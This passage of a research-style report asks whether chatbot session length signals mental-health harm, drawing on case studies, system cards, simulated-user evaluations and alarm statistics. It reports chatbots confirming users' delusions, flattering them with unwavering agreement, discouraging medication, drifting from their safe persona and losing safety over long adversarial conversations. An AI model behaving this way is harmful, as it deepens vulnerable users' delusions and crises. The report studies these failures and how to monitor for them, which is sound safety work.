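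Mania makes it even harder to tell whether the long conversations or the illness came first, because it can leave people sleepless and talkative. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who had long, intense conversations with ChatGPT after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He slept about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness, in which case the long conversations were at least partly a symptom. The conversations may also have harmed him, because ChatGPT discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic.

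His illness developed within about a week. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, mentions a healthcare worker who became convinced after two nights of chatbot use that her dead brother was communicating with her. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a slower drift over days or weeks, in which compulsive use and lost sleep may come before a crisis. An alarm based on months of use would be too slow for the first two patients, but one triggered by a single very long night might have come in time.

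### What a comparison group would add

All these studies start with people who were harmed and report how many of them were heavy users. A warning system needs the share of heavy users who will be harmed, which can't be worked out from that figure alone.

Take the 22.7% of accounts that described intensive use, and suppose for a moment that the figure is exact. If 1% of all chatbot users chat that intensively, the odds of intensive use are 29 times as high among the harmed as among users in general:

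(0.227 ÷ 0.773) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 29.

The ratio falls to 2.6 if 10% of users chat for most of their waking hours, and to exactly 1, meaning no association with harm, if 22.7% do. The true share is surely well below 22.7%, so some association seems likely, but we can't tell from the reports how strong it is.

A case-control study could test whether long sessions are a warning sign by comparing the logs of people who were harmed with those of similar people who used the same chatbots in the same months but were not harmed. Both groups would need to hand over their complete histories, because a harmed person who submits only their worst conversation will look like a heavier user than they were. Clinicians would have to date the start of each illness without seeing the logs, and the researchers would count only the hours before that date. Otherwise, hours spent chatting during the sleepless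 nights of a manic episode would appear to have caused it.

Two control groups would be better than one. Comparing people who were harmed with ordinary users would show whether the harmed people had unusually long sessions. Comparing them with patients with psychosis who used chatbots without getting worse, like the 17 in Bergson and colleagues' study, would show whether session length helps predict harm among people already known to be ill.

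Such a study would need only about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, if intensive use occurred in 23% of cases and 10% of controls. That is still several times the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could at least show whether the long sessions came before or after the first symptoms.

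## Do chatbots behave less safely as a conversation gets longer?

Some do, and this is the best technical reason for counting turns. A long conversation could matter because it affects the chatbot, even if it had no effect on the user. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but many messages later gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

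### What a growing conversation does to the model

Before every reply, a chatbot's software gives the language model the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and the model continues that text. Engineers call this input the context. The model itself is the same at message 500 as at message 1, so any change in its behaviour has to come from the context.

One problem is that the developer's instructions compete with more and more text. A mechanism called attention sets how strongly each earlier word influences the next one, and the shares add up to 100%. As a simplification, suppose each word of the instructions gets w times as much attention as a word of conversation. With m words of instructions and n words of conversation,

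share of attention on the instructions = wm ÷ (wm + n).

If there are 1,000 words of instructions and w is 20, the instructions' share of attention is 98% after 500 words of conversation and 29% after 50,000. Real models don't spread their attention this evenly, and much of a chatbot's caution comes from its training rather than written instructions, so this can only be part of the explanation. But *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found a similar effect in models told to play a certain character. They began to lose the character within a few turns, as they paid less attention to the instructions.

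The chatbot's own replies also become part of the context. A model trained on human writing has learned that speakers usually stay in character. If the chatbot has agreed for fifty messages that a satellite is sending the user signals, it is unlikely to suggest seeing a doctor in its next reply.

A chatbot's agreement also changes what the user writes. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, give the example of a user who believes the neighbours are watching. The chatbot validates the belief, the user feels understood and shares a more elaborate theory, and the chatbot validates that too. Nothing interrupts the loop because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, which tends to make the chatbots agreeable.

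A chatbot can also lose access to earlier warning signs. Once a conversation exceeds the maximum context size, the software has to cut or summarize the oldest messages. If those messages mentioned suicidal thoughts, a later question may look innocent. The same can happen when the person opens a new chat. To address this, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and can use in later chats (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

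None of these mechanisms depends on how long a session lasts. Someone who sends ten messages in three hours gives the chatbot only a short context. Someone who chats all day but keeps opening new chats starts each one with a nearly empty context, unless a memory feature carries material over. But a thread that somebody reopens for ten minutes every evening keeps growing. A limit meant to catch a drifting chatbot should therefore be based on the amount of text in the conversation rather than on time.

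### OpenAI's figures

Two months after its admission, OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had collected long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in them. When users asked for self-harm instructions, the new version of GPT-5 was safer and stayed safe more consistently as conversations grew longer.

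In May 2026, OpenAI announced that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by a further 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could also mean a relative increase, such as from 40% to 60%, or an increase of 50 percentage points, such as from 40% to 90%.

The system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for the August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives actual scores. OpenAI had simulated users hold extended conversations with its models and react to what the models wrote. The scores show the share of replies that complied with its safety policies:

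| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |

The share of replies about self-harm that broke the policy tripled from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with the August model. OpenAI considers this change statistically significant, but it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. The tests are deliberately hard, so 9.9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Still, a newer model isn't automatically safer in long conversations. The earlier "95%" also looks less solid because a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored only 81.6% on a different test of long conversations.

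An average over all replies doesn't show whether a chatbot becomes less safe as a conversation gets longer. In a conversation with 50 replies, a score of 90% could come from five failures scattered throughout or from 45 good replies followed by five bad ones. Only the second pattern would be a reason to step in after a certain number of turns.

OpenAI tested its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is usually clear only from the whole conversation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on all of these tests. A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to drift, but it can also help the chatbot recognize that something is wrong, because each message may add a clue.

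### Delusion and distress at the same length

Outside researchers at Common Sense Media (2025), which rates media and technology for families, also found that testing one reply at a time isn't enough. They warned that chatbots' strong answers to single messages hide failures that appear over several turns when teenagers seek mental-health support. But a failure late in a conversation may have more to do with what the user has started to say than with the number of messages.

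*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of delusions from the effect of length by comparing conversations of equal length. A language model played 30 fictional people, based on 40 publicly reported cases, in conversations of 16 exchanges (each a user message and a reply). Each person started with casual talk, became mildly and then moderately distressed, and mentioned self-harm, suicide or hurting others in the last four exchanges. In one version, the person was only distressed. In the matched version, they also had a delusion, such as believing that the AI was sentient or that they had received a divine revelation.

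Another model scored every reply on whether it confirmed the delusion, enabled harm, or directed the person towards help. Its scores on these points agreed well with human raters' scores. Across 4,200 conversations, the choice of chatbot mattered most. In the delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%.

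The two better chatbots became more protective as the conversations went on. When the delusional person first showed mild distress, in the fifth exchange, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested help 67% of the time, and by the eighth it almost always did. It was also more dismissive of people's feelings than GPT-5.5. The small model OLMo-3-7B rarely suggested help throughout. In the last four exchanges, it did so in 8.3% of its replies to delusional people, compared with 37.2% when the same people were distressed but not delusional. Both sets of conversations had the same number of exchanges, so length can't explain that difference.

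The weaker models still detected distress late in conversations but often failed to act on it. When the researchers asked them to assess it before replying, they identified at least moderate distress in 88% or more of the final exchanges with delusional people.

Aquilina and colleagues suspect that accumulated agreement makes chatbots behave less safely. In delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer suggestions of help (r = −0.44), but in other conversations they were associated with slightly more (r = 0.26). This fits the idea that accepting a story makes a chatbot more likely to continue it, but the correlation doesn't prove it. A poorly trained model might both accept premises and fail to suggest help from the start, without one causing the other.

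The researchers also varied how quickly the distress grew, and it made no detectable difference. This doesn't show that length is harmless, because the person first mentioned harm in the thirteenth exchange in every version. The chatbots might have handled the same message better in the third exchange.

### Coding, therapy and philosophy

If length alone caused drift, models should drift in long conversations on any topic. Lu and colleagues tested this by measuring drift in models' internal activity. They recorded that activity while three open models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a prophet. From the recordings they derived a scale, the "Assistant Axis", that measures how close a model is to its usual helpful character.

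They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 exchanges on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models, and with each of the three AI systems that played the user. Counting turns would give the same risk estimate for fifteen exchanges about a software bug as for fifteen about whether the chatbot is conscious.

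The content of the most recent user message best predicted the model's position on the axis. It accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. But the latest message also depends on the conversation so far. Few people begin by telling a chatbot that they can feel something behind its words, and they may say so only after an hour of encouragement.

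If the latest message matters this much, drift should be reversible, and in one of their examples it was. Lu and colleagues told Alibaba's Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and it complied with one unethical request after another. A series of practical questions then moved it back towards its usual persona, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts, even though the conversation was longer by then.

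Across many roles, a model's drift from its usual persona correlated moderately with harmful answers to the next question (r = 0.39 to 0.52). But the kind of role also matters, since a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even though both are about equally far from the usual persona. None of the three models was a frontier model, so the commercial chatbots of 2026 may drift less.

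### When the subject stays the same

The strongest evidence that length has an effect comes from a much more hostile test. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a simulated user pursue the same harmful request for up to 101 messages. They tried two such requests on three open models. On average, 96% of first replies were safe, compared with 49% at message 11 and about 31% at message 101.

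The user's messages generally became milder later on, but the replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the replies depend on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, which is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' result. Salmani and Lewis warn that a mild message can still pursue a harmful goal indirectly, so the user may not have backed down as much as it seems. A lonely person also behaves very differently from someone who asks for forbidden information fifty times.

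Even if the measured decline is accurate, it gives little support to a limit at some large number of turns. The share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points over the first ten messages and by less than 20 over the next ninety, so a warning at message 100 would come long after most of the decline.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary mental-health conversations. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or wanting permission for something risky. Simulated users with each combination talked to nine chatbots in 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. Another model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. The ratings rose as conversations went on, and faster for users with mania or psychosis.

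Part of this rise probably comes from the study's design. The simulated user was trying to provoke a failure, and the conversation ended once it succeeded. Even if every reply had the same 10% chance of failing, each failed conversation would end on its worst reply and look like an escalation. The statistical test may also exaggerate the rise. It has 7,289 degrees of freedom, but the conversations contain only 6,329 exchanges, so the test seems to include data points that weren't exchanges. If the researchers repeated the last rating of conversations that had ended early, the rise would look steeper than it was.

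Individual conversations also varied widely around the average. In the earlier version of the paper, Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted them into four patterns: those that stayed safe, those that got worse gradually, those that got worse after the first exchange and stayed that way, and those that got worse and then recovered. The frequency of each pattern depended on the chatbot and the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, so it can hardly have got worse over time. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Simulated users without a mental-health vulnerability received far fewer concerning replies than vulnerable ones, even though both groups had the same six aims.

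In one experiment in this study, researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, and the later exchanges became safer, according to the University of Oxford. Because they changed the reply themselves, the result is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that a chatbot's early mistakes make later ones more likely. It also suggests that the time to step in is at the first bad reply, whether that comes early or late in the conversation.

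### How far to trust simulated users

Almost all of these tests use AI systems to simulate users. Individual exchanges can be convincing. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, clinicians rated exchanges for realism and gave 80% of them one of the two highest scores. Imitating a person over a whole conversation is harder, because a simulated user keeps following its script when a real one might get bored, go to bed or ask a relative for advice.

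Imitating people's writing more closely solves only part of this problem. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built its simulated users from real Reddit users' posts, so they have similar vocabulary and concerns. But a person's old posts don't show how they would react to a chatbot that agreed with them. Researchers also instruct many simulated users to provoke failures, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

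The simulated conversations are also much shorter than those in which people came to harm. Sixteen exchanges are 32 messages, and Salmani and Lewis's test had 101, while nearly all the people in Moore and colleagues' study had at least one conversation of more than 400 messages.

A better experiment would use real conversations, with permission, instead of a simulated user. Researchers would add the same final message, such as one expressing despair, after 10, 100 or 1,000 earlier messages. Half of these histories would be about code and half about a growing delusion. Length itself would be the likely cause if the reply got worse after 1,000 messages about code. If it got worse only after the delusional messages, counting turns would not measure the cause.

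## How well would a time threshold identify people at risk?

A time threshold misses some people who are at risk and flags others who are fine. The number of errors depends on how closely session length tracks harm and on how rare the harm is.

### Four numbers

Four numbers describe how an alarm performs:

- sensitivity = flagged people at risk ÷ all people at risk
- specificity = unflagged people not at risk ÷ all people not at risk
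- base rate = people at risk ÷ all users
- positive predictive value = flagged people at risk ÷ all flagged people

Someone who receives an alert mostly needs the predictive value, which is the chance that this particular alarm is right. It follows from the other three numbers:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

The share of flagged users who are at risk equals the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, true and false. When few people are at risk, even a small error rate among everyone else can produce more false alarms than true ones.

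Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about crises such as suicide or psychosis. The filter flagged 99.0% of the crisis messages and 0.8% of the others, so 99.2% of the messages it flagged were about crises. The researchers calculate that this share would fall to 38% if only one message in 200 were about a crisis, because there would be far more harmless messages for each crisis message and the filter would still flag 0.8% of them.

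### A million users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. It gave the same figure for people whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% for people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to more than one group, so we can't add the figures.

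The following example takes its base rate from the figure for attachment, and everything else in it is hypothetical. Of 1,000,000 weekly users, 1,500 are heavily attached. A company flags the 5% of users who spend the most time with the chatbot, which is 50,000 people. Suppose they include 20% of the attached users, four times as many as a random selection would. Then the alarm produces

- 0.20 × 1,500 = 300 true alarms,
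- 50,000 − 300 = 49,700 false alarms,
- a predictive value of 300 ÷ 50,000 = 0.6%,
- and 1,200 attached users whom it misses.

Even if all 1,500 attached users were among the heaviest 5%, the alarm's predictive value would be only 3%, because the company would still be flagging 50,000 people. Raising the threshold would flag fewer people, but would probably miss more of the attached users.

If the company instead used a detector that analyzes the messages, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the detector would correctly flag 1,200 attached users and wrongly flag 9,985 others. Its predictive value would be 10.7%, about 18 times that of the time alarm, although about nine in ten flags would still be wrong.

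Real detectors can reach such accuracy, at least for suicide and self-harm. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers. The model judged each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three judgements were positive. Clinicians who did not see these judgements read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. The model had flagged those six and five others, so its predictive value was 55%. But the base rate was 1%, almost seven times the figure in our example. With only six cases, the true sensitivity could also be as low as 54%.

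The Verily filter shows how fragile these results can be. On 794 messages from another dataset, its specificity fell to 85.9%. The harmless messages in the first test were about such things as appointments and insurance, so they may have been unusually easy to tell from a crisis. Here is what each alarm would do if it kept its measured accuracy among a million users with 1,500 cases:

| Alarm | Cases found | False alarms | Predictive value |
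|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by time (hypothetical) | 300 | 49,700 | 0.6% |
| Content detector (hypothetical) | 1,200 | 9,985 | 10.7% |
| Detector tested on Ash | 1,500 | about 8,400 | about 15% |
| Verily filter, first dataset | 1,485 | about 8,000 | about 16% |
| Verily filter, second dataset | 1,473 | about 140,800 | about 1% |

In the last row, the filter finds nearly five times as many cases as the timer, but its predictive value is hardly better. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters produce too many false alarms to be used fully automatically.

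The table also makes the real detectors look better than they are, because the researchers measured errors per message or per conversation, and one person can have many conversations and send many messages in a week. If a filter wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless messages and somebody sends 50 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. Waiting for three flagged messages would reduce this to less than 1% if the errors are independent. They may not be, since a novelist writing a dark chapter could trigger the filter repeatedly. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of 114 conversations with companion chatbots, supports waiting for a pattern. It found that signs of emotional overreliance were fairly widespread but intermittent, while harm to relationships was much less common. But waiting for three flagged messages would miss someone who mentions suicide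 only once.

OpenAI got its 0.15% figure by classifying what people wrote. Session lengths alone could not have produced it, so even this estimate of how badly a timer performs depends on reading content. Because attachment is rare, even a low false positive rate could greatly inflate the figure. A classifier that wrongly flagged one unattached user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1%, two thirds of the published figure, even if nobody were attached. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases and warns that its estimates may change materially. If the true rate were 0.05%, the predictive value of the time alarm would fall from 0.6% to 0.2%.

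### What a correlation buys

The assumption that the heaviest 5% of users include 20% of the cases was a guess. We can check it against research on screens and chatbots, where the correlations between time and harm are mostly between 0.05 and 0.2.

Suppose that time and harm are jointly normal. Both then follow bell curves, and

harm = r × time + √(1 − r²) × everything else,

with each quantity in standard deviations from its average. The heaviest 5% of users are on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in time. If r = 0.2, we would expect their harm to be 0.2 × 2.06 = 0.41 standard deviations above the mean. The worst-off 5% of all users begin at 1.645, so a typical heavy user gets there only if everything else adds at least

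(1.645 − 0.41) ÷ √(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 1.26 standard deviations.

That happens to about 10% of people. If r = 0.1, the figure is about 7%, and picking users at random would give 5%. The same model also tells us how many of the very worst-off users an alarm at the top 5% would find:

| Correlation between time and harm | Heaviest 5% who are among the worst-off 5% | Worst-off 0.15% whom the alarm finds |
|---|---|---|
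| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 49% |

The alarm would find 20% of the cases only if the correlation were about 0.25, which is higher than nearly all the correlations in the literature. The example therefore somewhat overstated how well the alarm would work. With a correlation of 0.1, its predictive value would be about 0.3%.

However, this model assumes that each extra hour goes with the same amount of extra harm. A time threshold could do far better if the harm were concentrated among the heaviest users. In the earlier example, a chatbot makes its heaviest 1% of users lonelier by two standard deviations and affects nobody else. The correlation is only about 0.05, but roughly 62% of that 1% would be among the loneliest 5% of all users. The straight-line model with the same correlation predicts that less than 7% of them would be.

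Some evidence supports such a bend. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants in the ChatGPT trial into ten groups by total time, the groups with the most time had significant increases in emotional dependence and significant drops in socialization. For most of the emotional cues they searched for, though, most power users of voice mode showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations or not at all. An emotional cue isn't a harm, but if most of the heaviest users were being harmed, their conversations would probably show such cues more often.

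### Work, restarts and short crises

A programmer who supervises a coding agent for six hours a day would set off a three-hour alarm every working day. A company could exempt coding, but it would then have to check what each session was about, which would lose most of the simplicity of a timer.

A time threshold can also miss people who divide their hours between different companies' chatbots. Counting time per account stops a new chat from resetting the timer, but no company can see how long its users spend with a competitor. Someone who spends two hours every evening on each of two companion apps stays below a three-hour limit on both. Content detectors have a similar limitation, because the safety summaries that OpenAI uses to connect ChatGPT conversations don't cover a user's conversations on another company's app.

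Short crises are the hardest for a time threshold to detect. Any threshold low enough to flag someone who sends a single message about wanting to die would also flag ordinary users.

### When the measure becomes a target

These gaps are likely to widen once companies or regulators act on session length. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more simply as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure."

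*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways a metric can fail when it becomes a target. All four could affect a limit on chatbot time.

Hours of use are imperfectly correlated with risk, so selecting users by hours alone also picks out programmers and people with open-ended hobbies. This is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for everything else that raises it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

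Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range no longer holds at the extremes. For example, an account active for 20 hours a day may belong to a script or to a family sharing a password, so its activity is weak evidence of one person's loneliness.

Causal Goodhart is the mistake of trying to change a goal by changing a proxy that doesn't cause it. If lonely people turn to chatbots for company, closing the app after three hours reduces their time with the chatbot but doesn't give them more friends.

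In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the measure. A user who wants to keep talking can switch to another app. A company under pressure to report fewer long sessions could lower its cut-off for inactivity. In the earlier example, lowering the cut-off reduced the chatter's longest session from almost 14 hours to about ten minutes.

### What medicine asks of a proxy

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A trial that waits for heart attacks or deaths can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, instead. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) explain that a valid surrogate must be strongly associated with the outcome of interest among individuals, and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must closely track its effect on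 that outcome across trials.

A surrogate can predict outcomes for individual patients even when a treatment's effect on the surrogate barely predicts its effect on those outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Patients with no detectable tumour after pre-surgery drug treatment had less than half the usual rate of relapse and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on how many patients had no detectable tumour accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events.

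Improving a surrogate can even worsen the outcome it is meant to predict. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with death from heart disease. Regulators approved it on that basis, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death.

A company that uses long chatbot sessions as a warning sign only needs an association between session length and harm in individuals, but it must be strong enough to be useful given the base rate of harm. So far, it isn't. A company that says its users are safer because average sessions have become 20% shorter also needs evidence from trials, because it is making a claim about the effects of an intervention. Researchers would have to run several randomized trials of different ways to shorten sessions and check whether harm fell most where time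 fell most. For surrogates in cancer trials, Manyara and colleagues describe the correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome as low if it is 0.7 or less and high if it is 0.85 or more. There are too few chatbot trials, and they differ too much, to calculate this correlation. In the trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks, those who had used it for more minutes a day did not detectably benefit more.

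Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a good predictor can be a bad surrogate, and each probably applies to session length. First, a treatment may affect the outcome directly. An update that stops a chatbot from endorsing delusions could prevent harm without shortening sessions. Second, the surrogate and the outcome may share a confounder. A divorce, for example, could lead to both longer sessions and psychological harm. Third, doctors may change a patient's treatment because of the surrogate. Similarly, if users flagged for long sessions get help and recover, long sessions will no longer predict harm, and researchers could later wrongly conclude that the alarm was pointless.

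A surrogate that works in one setting may also fail in another. In one analysis of advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effects on how long patients lived without their disease getting worse accounted for 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. In a later analysis, after more drugs became available for patients whose first treatment failed, the figure was 46%. Chatbots change much faster than cancer care, so a time threshold validated on one companion app in 2025 would need new evidence for a different app or a newer model.

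### The case for keeping the clock

A company can measure the time people spend with a chatbot without reading their messages. This protects the privacy of people who tell a chatbot things they would not tell their family, and it also saves work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. The hypothetical content detector above raises 11,185 alarms per million users each week. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take about 930 hours, or a full working week for 23 people.

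Time is also hard to dispute once everyone agrees how to count it. Reviewers disagree more about content, and how much depends on the question. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when they assessed whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable. Stamatis and colleagues' reviewers agreed in 97% of cases on an easier question, whether a conversation contained suicidal or self-harm content. A detector can still miss such content because of how it is worded. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close they were to it, and the safety classifier did not react when they later used only the code. A time threshold doesn't depend on wording, but it would help only if that user also stayed for a long time.

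The best argument for time may be that it can add information to other signals. Suppose the company applies both alarms from the worked example, and that the errors of one are unrelated to the errors of the other. Of the 1,200 attached users whom the content detector finds, 20%, or 240, are also in the top 5% by time. Of its 9,985 false alarms, only about 5%, or 497, are. The predictive value for people whom both alarms flag is therefore

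240 ÷ (240 + 497) ≈ 33%,

which is three times the value for the content detector alone. Requiring both alarms would miss 84% of the cases, so it would be a bad rule for deciding whom to help. But reviewers with 11,185 alerts could sensibly start with those 737.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because the classifier's errors are likely related to how much people use the chatbot. Phang and colleagues point out that a long conversation gives a classifier more chances to make a mistake, since one flagged message is enough to mark the whole conversation. Heavy users would then account for a disproportionate share of the false alarms. If the heaviest 5% of users produced 20% of the false alarms as well as 20% of the true ones, knowing their hours would not help distinguish true alarms from false ones.

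Session length may also be less useful than other measures calculated from timestamps. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults when they had started using chatbots, how their use had changed, how often they used them and how long their sessions lasted. Frequency and change over time seemed to be more useful indicators of dependence than session length. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) argues that people's reasons for using AI may matter more than how much they use it, and notes that logs can reveal both. But timestamps show only the amount of use, so a company will usually have to look at what people wrote to learn their reasons.

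## What do the content and emotional tone of a conversation reveal?

Content and emotional tone can reveal things that session length can't, such as whether a chatbot keeps confirming a false belief or whether a user has mentioned suicide. People can't read millions of conversations a day, so a company needs a content monitor, which is software that labels messages and raises an alarm when the labels suggest a problem. How well it works depends on how accurate the labels are and how it combines them.

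### From labels to an alarm

Many monitors use a language model to read conversations. The model receives a message, or several consecutive messages, and a written definition of what to look for, then answers yes or no or gives a score. The monitor adds up or averages the scores within a conversation and, if the company allows it, across all of a person's conversations. It can raise an alarm when the combined score reaches a certain level or rises quickly.

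*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that a conversation can become unsafe even when every message scores below the threshold, so the scores need to be combined.

Suppose two people each exchange 80 messages with a chatbot. One is grieving for her father and writes about him throughout. The other asks about physics and gradually comes to believe that he has discovered a new force. A model scores each block of ten messages from 0 (no concern) to 10. The monitor starts with the first block's score and then updates a running score:

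running score = ½ × previous running score + ½ × latest block's score.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief, block score | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grief, running score | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Physics, block score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Physics, running score | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.8 |

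The two conversations are equally long and have the same average block score, 3.75, so neither length nor average score distinguishes them. An alarm set for a running score of 5 goes off in block 7 of the physics conversation and never in the grieving woman's. An alarm set for a rise of three points over four blocks goes off in the physics conversation twenty messages earlier, in block 5, when its score is still lower than the other conversation's.

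The early warning would produce some false alarms, because many people start with small talk and take a while to get to what is bothering them, and their scores would rise too. The alarm also needs earlier scores for comparison. If the man opened a new chat after block 4, a monitor that started afresh with every chat would have none until block 9. To avoid this, the company would have to store the score with his account.

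A running score can also hide one serious message. If a block with a score of 9 follows a run of zeros, the running score is only 4.5 and no alarm goes off, even if that block contained a suicide plan. So a monitor needs a rule that lets some messages trigger an alarm regardless of the running score.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) grades chatbots in simulated conversations. A model rates each user message on a five-step scale from no risk to suicidal action, then judges whether the chatbot recognized the risk. A chatbot that recognizes the risk in at least 60% of the risky turns gets the top grade, unless it misses a turn about planning or action. The middle grade is much too easy to get, because it requires only 15% of the possible points. A full recognition earns one point and a partial recognition earns half a point, so one of each is enough in ten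 risky turns.

### A million words with ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks believing that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. His conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words and 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). He gave up these beliefs with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

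Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He ran some of the conversations through some of the safety classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published after their joint research on ChatGPT. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that these classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Futurism gave the same percentages for ChatGPT's messages to Brooks in general, but this is justified only if the 200 messages are representative of the full million words.

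The percentages cover the whole sample, so we can't tell from them on which day an alarm would first have gone off. An alarm might go off when at least eight of ten consecutive replies show unwavering agreement. If ChatGPT had been this agreeable from the beginning, with each reply having an 85% chance of showing such agreement independently of the others, the first ten replies would have had an 82% chance of setting off the alarm. It would probably have gone off on the first day, perhaps before Brooks believed anything false.

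But such an alarm is useful only if ChatGPT is less agreeable with other users than it was with Brooks. If 30% of its replies in ordinary conversations show unwavering agreement, about 0.2% of ten-reply stretches would set off the alarm. If 60% do, the figure is 17%, and the company would flag a large share of its users. We can't tell from Brooks's transcripts which is closer to the truth. To find out, someone would have to run the same classifiers on the conversations of people who came to no harm.

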